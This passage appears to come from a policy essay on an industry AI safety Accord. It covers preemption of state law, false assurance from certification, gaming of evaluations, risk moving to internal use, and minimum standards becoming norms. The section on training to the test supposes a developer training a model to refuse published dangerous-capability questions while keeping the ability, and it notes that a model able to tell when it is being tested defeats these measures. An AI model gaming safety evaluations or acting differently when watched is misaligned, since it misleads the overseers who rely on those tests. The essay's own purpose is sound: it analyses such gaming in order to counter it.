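Voluntary practice can also lead to law. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, the Seoul commitments turned this into a promise, and California's Senate Bill 53 then required it of large developers. The Accord's standards could also become law, since its text allows for later laws. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord's combination of internal controls, independent testing and board oversight is already familiar in other regulated industries.

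The companies that write the first version then have a lot of influence over the law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would require testing, openness about the findings and independent evaluation. The government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July.

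AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that making the Accord law would favour its signatories, who already have the teams and committees it describes. If the law exempted weaker models, as Hassabis proposes for the standards body, most smaller developers would not have to pay for these teams and committees.

A federal law based on voluntary practice does the most damage if it also bars states from requiring more. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers related to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November the act's co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override only weaker state laws. For example, a failed Utah bill would have required companies to report safety incidents within 15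 days. If it had passed and a federal law allowed 30 days, the original clause would void Utah's rule, while Trahan's would keep it.

Even with a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective if one requires faster reports and the other more detailed ones. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues for a single national approach on the grounds that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

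The pledge's terms could also limit pre-emption. The pledge could expire after two years unless the signatories renewed it, which would give legislators a regular occasion to compare it with a statute. Signatories could also promise not to lobby against any law that requires only what they say they already do. An honest company would lose almost nothing by promising this, so a refusal would give some reason to doubt the company's claims about its practices.

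### False assurance

A hospital may conclude that a model is safe because it passed its tests. Suppose ten of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and testers catch seven of those ten and approve the other 93 models. About 3% of approved models then have a dangerous flaw, compared with 10% of all new models. But if approval leads customers to use these models for work where a flaw does four times as much damage, the three flawed models do more harm than all ten would have done in less important work.

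The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier made eight visits in ten years, all announced in advance. It never inspected the implants or the company's business records. The certifier mainly assessed a management system, but patients could easily think that somebody had checked the implants. The Accord's auditors will similarly assess a company's controls, and the public could easily think that they have approved its models.

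Protection doesn't always make people careless. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that drivers took more risks once they had to wear a belt. That finding may not apply to a hospital relying on an AI evaluation, because the hospital can't see what the tester missed, while a driver can still see the road.

Only half of this effect is documented in AI. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounts, the early-warning systems developers had built over several years clearly failed in the summer of 2026, and that the companies discovered virtually all the incidents after they happened. It is much less clear whether any customer took a bigger risk because a model had passed a test.

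The best remedy is probably to measure how much evaluators miss. A standards body could build a dangerous flaw into some models, give evaluators a mix of flawed and unaltered models without saying which are which, and count how many of the flaws they find. A certificate could then give the evaluators' detection rate for such flaws (for example, about seven in ten), list the risks they didn't test for, and expire when the developer changes the model. The rate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, but reporting it would still be less misleading than reporting only that the model passed.

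### Training to the test

When a release depends on a test, developers have a reason to prepare for that specific test. Schools have had this problem for decades. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district that switched to a new standardised test. Scores fell sharply, then recovered over the next few years. But when the researchers gave the old test again, pupils scored lower than earlier pupils had, apparently because teachers had focused more on whichever test was in use than on the subject itself.

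Something similar has happened with AI models. For years, developers compared their models on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the strongest did about equally well on both sets. Such contamination needn't be deliberate, since public problems easily end up in training data.

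A developer could lower its model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by training the model to refuse the published questions, without removing the underlying ability. If a model refuses 99% of the published questions but only 80% of new ones, the test understates its rate of dangerous answers by a factor of 20. There is no clear public case of a frontier developer doing this on purpose, but the incentive will grow if a release depends on the score.

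Held-out tests, which developers don't see in advance, are the obvious answer, and Hassabis wanted his standards body to write some. These tests work less well if a developer can retake them. If each version of a model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits ten versions has an 89% chance that at least one passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on a popular chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4. The body should therefore limit the number of attempts and report every one.

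Rotating the tasks helps when the old ones leak, but it makes scores harder to compare because a new set may be easier than the last. Exam boards deal with this by repeating a few old questions in each new paper, and a standards body could do the same as long as those questions stay secret. It could publish the rest of each set after retiring it, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. These measures should make ordinary gaming considerably harder, but they won't help much if a model can tell whenever it is being tested.

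### Moving the risk elsewhere

A rule about public release leaves a developer free to use the model internally, and may increase the risk from internal use. If a review takes a month, the developer's staff and agents could spend an extra month working with a model that hasn't been fully tested.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a release rule would not have stopped it. Alaska Native News reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed further incidents afterwards. But developers would have tested and used these models internally even without release rules, so the incidents aren't evidence that such rules had shifted risk from public release to internal use.

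Brazil's soy trade provides better data on the effects of a partial rule. In 2006 the main traders promised not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. Gibbs and colleagues, in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015), found that the share of new soy fields there that replaced forest fell from nearly 30% to about 1%. But the promise covered only the land where soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the same farm and still sell to the traders. It also left out the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon, where 11% to 23% of new soy fields each year still replaced natural vegetation. Farmers were already clearing the Cerrado before 2006, so these figures don't prove that the promise drove them there.

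A developer's internal use of its models resembles the rest of the farm, and a developer outside the agreement resembles the Cerrado. To address internal use, a standard can require tests and safeguards before staff first use a model. Companies may resist this because it will slow research, but it removes the advantage of keeping a risky model internal. Members could also tell the standards body in confidence how long they used each model before releasing it. If that period grew after a release rule took effect, the rule would probably be shifting some of the risk to internal use.

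Developers outside the agreement are harder to deal with. Customers who want a model with weak safeguards can switch to one of theirs, just as DNA customers who dislike screening can switch to a supplier that doesn't screen, and a voluntary body can't stop them. It can at least avoid counting the resulting drop in misuse of members' models as a success. If that misuse fell by half while misuse of other models doubled, the agreement might not have reduced misuse overall.

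### A minimum that becomes the norm

A minimum testing standard can reduce total testing if the most careful developer cuts back to the minimum. Suppose three developers test their models for three, five and ten weeks, then agree on a minimum of five. If the most careful one keeps testing for ten weeks, the total rises from 18 weeks to 20. But its finance department may ask why it tests for twice as long as the standard requires, and its lawyers may warn that promising more than the standard gives it more commitments it could break. If it drops to five weeks as well, the total falls to 15.

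The minimum makes the public safer if the danger comes mainly from the developer that used to test for three weeks, and less safe if it comes mainly from the one that used to test for ten.

The Accord creates conditions for companies to lower their precautions to the level it sets. AI Central argues that every signatory already used the controls the Accord describes, and that its standards are weaker than those any of them had publicly demanded. There is no good evidence so far that any company has cut its precautions to match. Before the Accord existed, several developers had already weakened their promises to pause, apparently because of competition.

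Anthropic and others hope for the opposite, a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pushes its rivals to copy it. Some of this has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI also followed it in admitting outside assessors, but gave them much less access. Rivals seem more willing to adopt a practice than to match its strictness, perhaps because the news mostly covers whether they have adopted it.

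Economic theory gives some support to both sides. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models a market with a better and a worse seller. A minimum standard forces the worse seller to improve. The better seller then improves too, because the two would have to compete on price if their products became too similar. The model assumes that buyers can see quality. If they see only that both sellers meet the standard, the better seller gains nothing by staying ahead.

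A standards body should therefore publish how far each member exceeds the minimum, as far as security allows, instead of giving them all the same label. It could also raise the minimum regularly. Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based efficiency standards for products such as air conditioners on the most efficient models on sale, and given other manufacturers several years to catch up.

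Copying this for AI would give a leading developer a reason to choose practices that are cheap for itself and expensive for its rivals, if it knew that everyone would have to follow them. The body would need to check that a practice makes models safer before requiring it, even if the practice came from a leading company.
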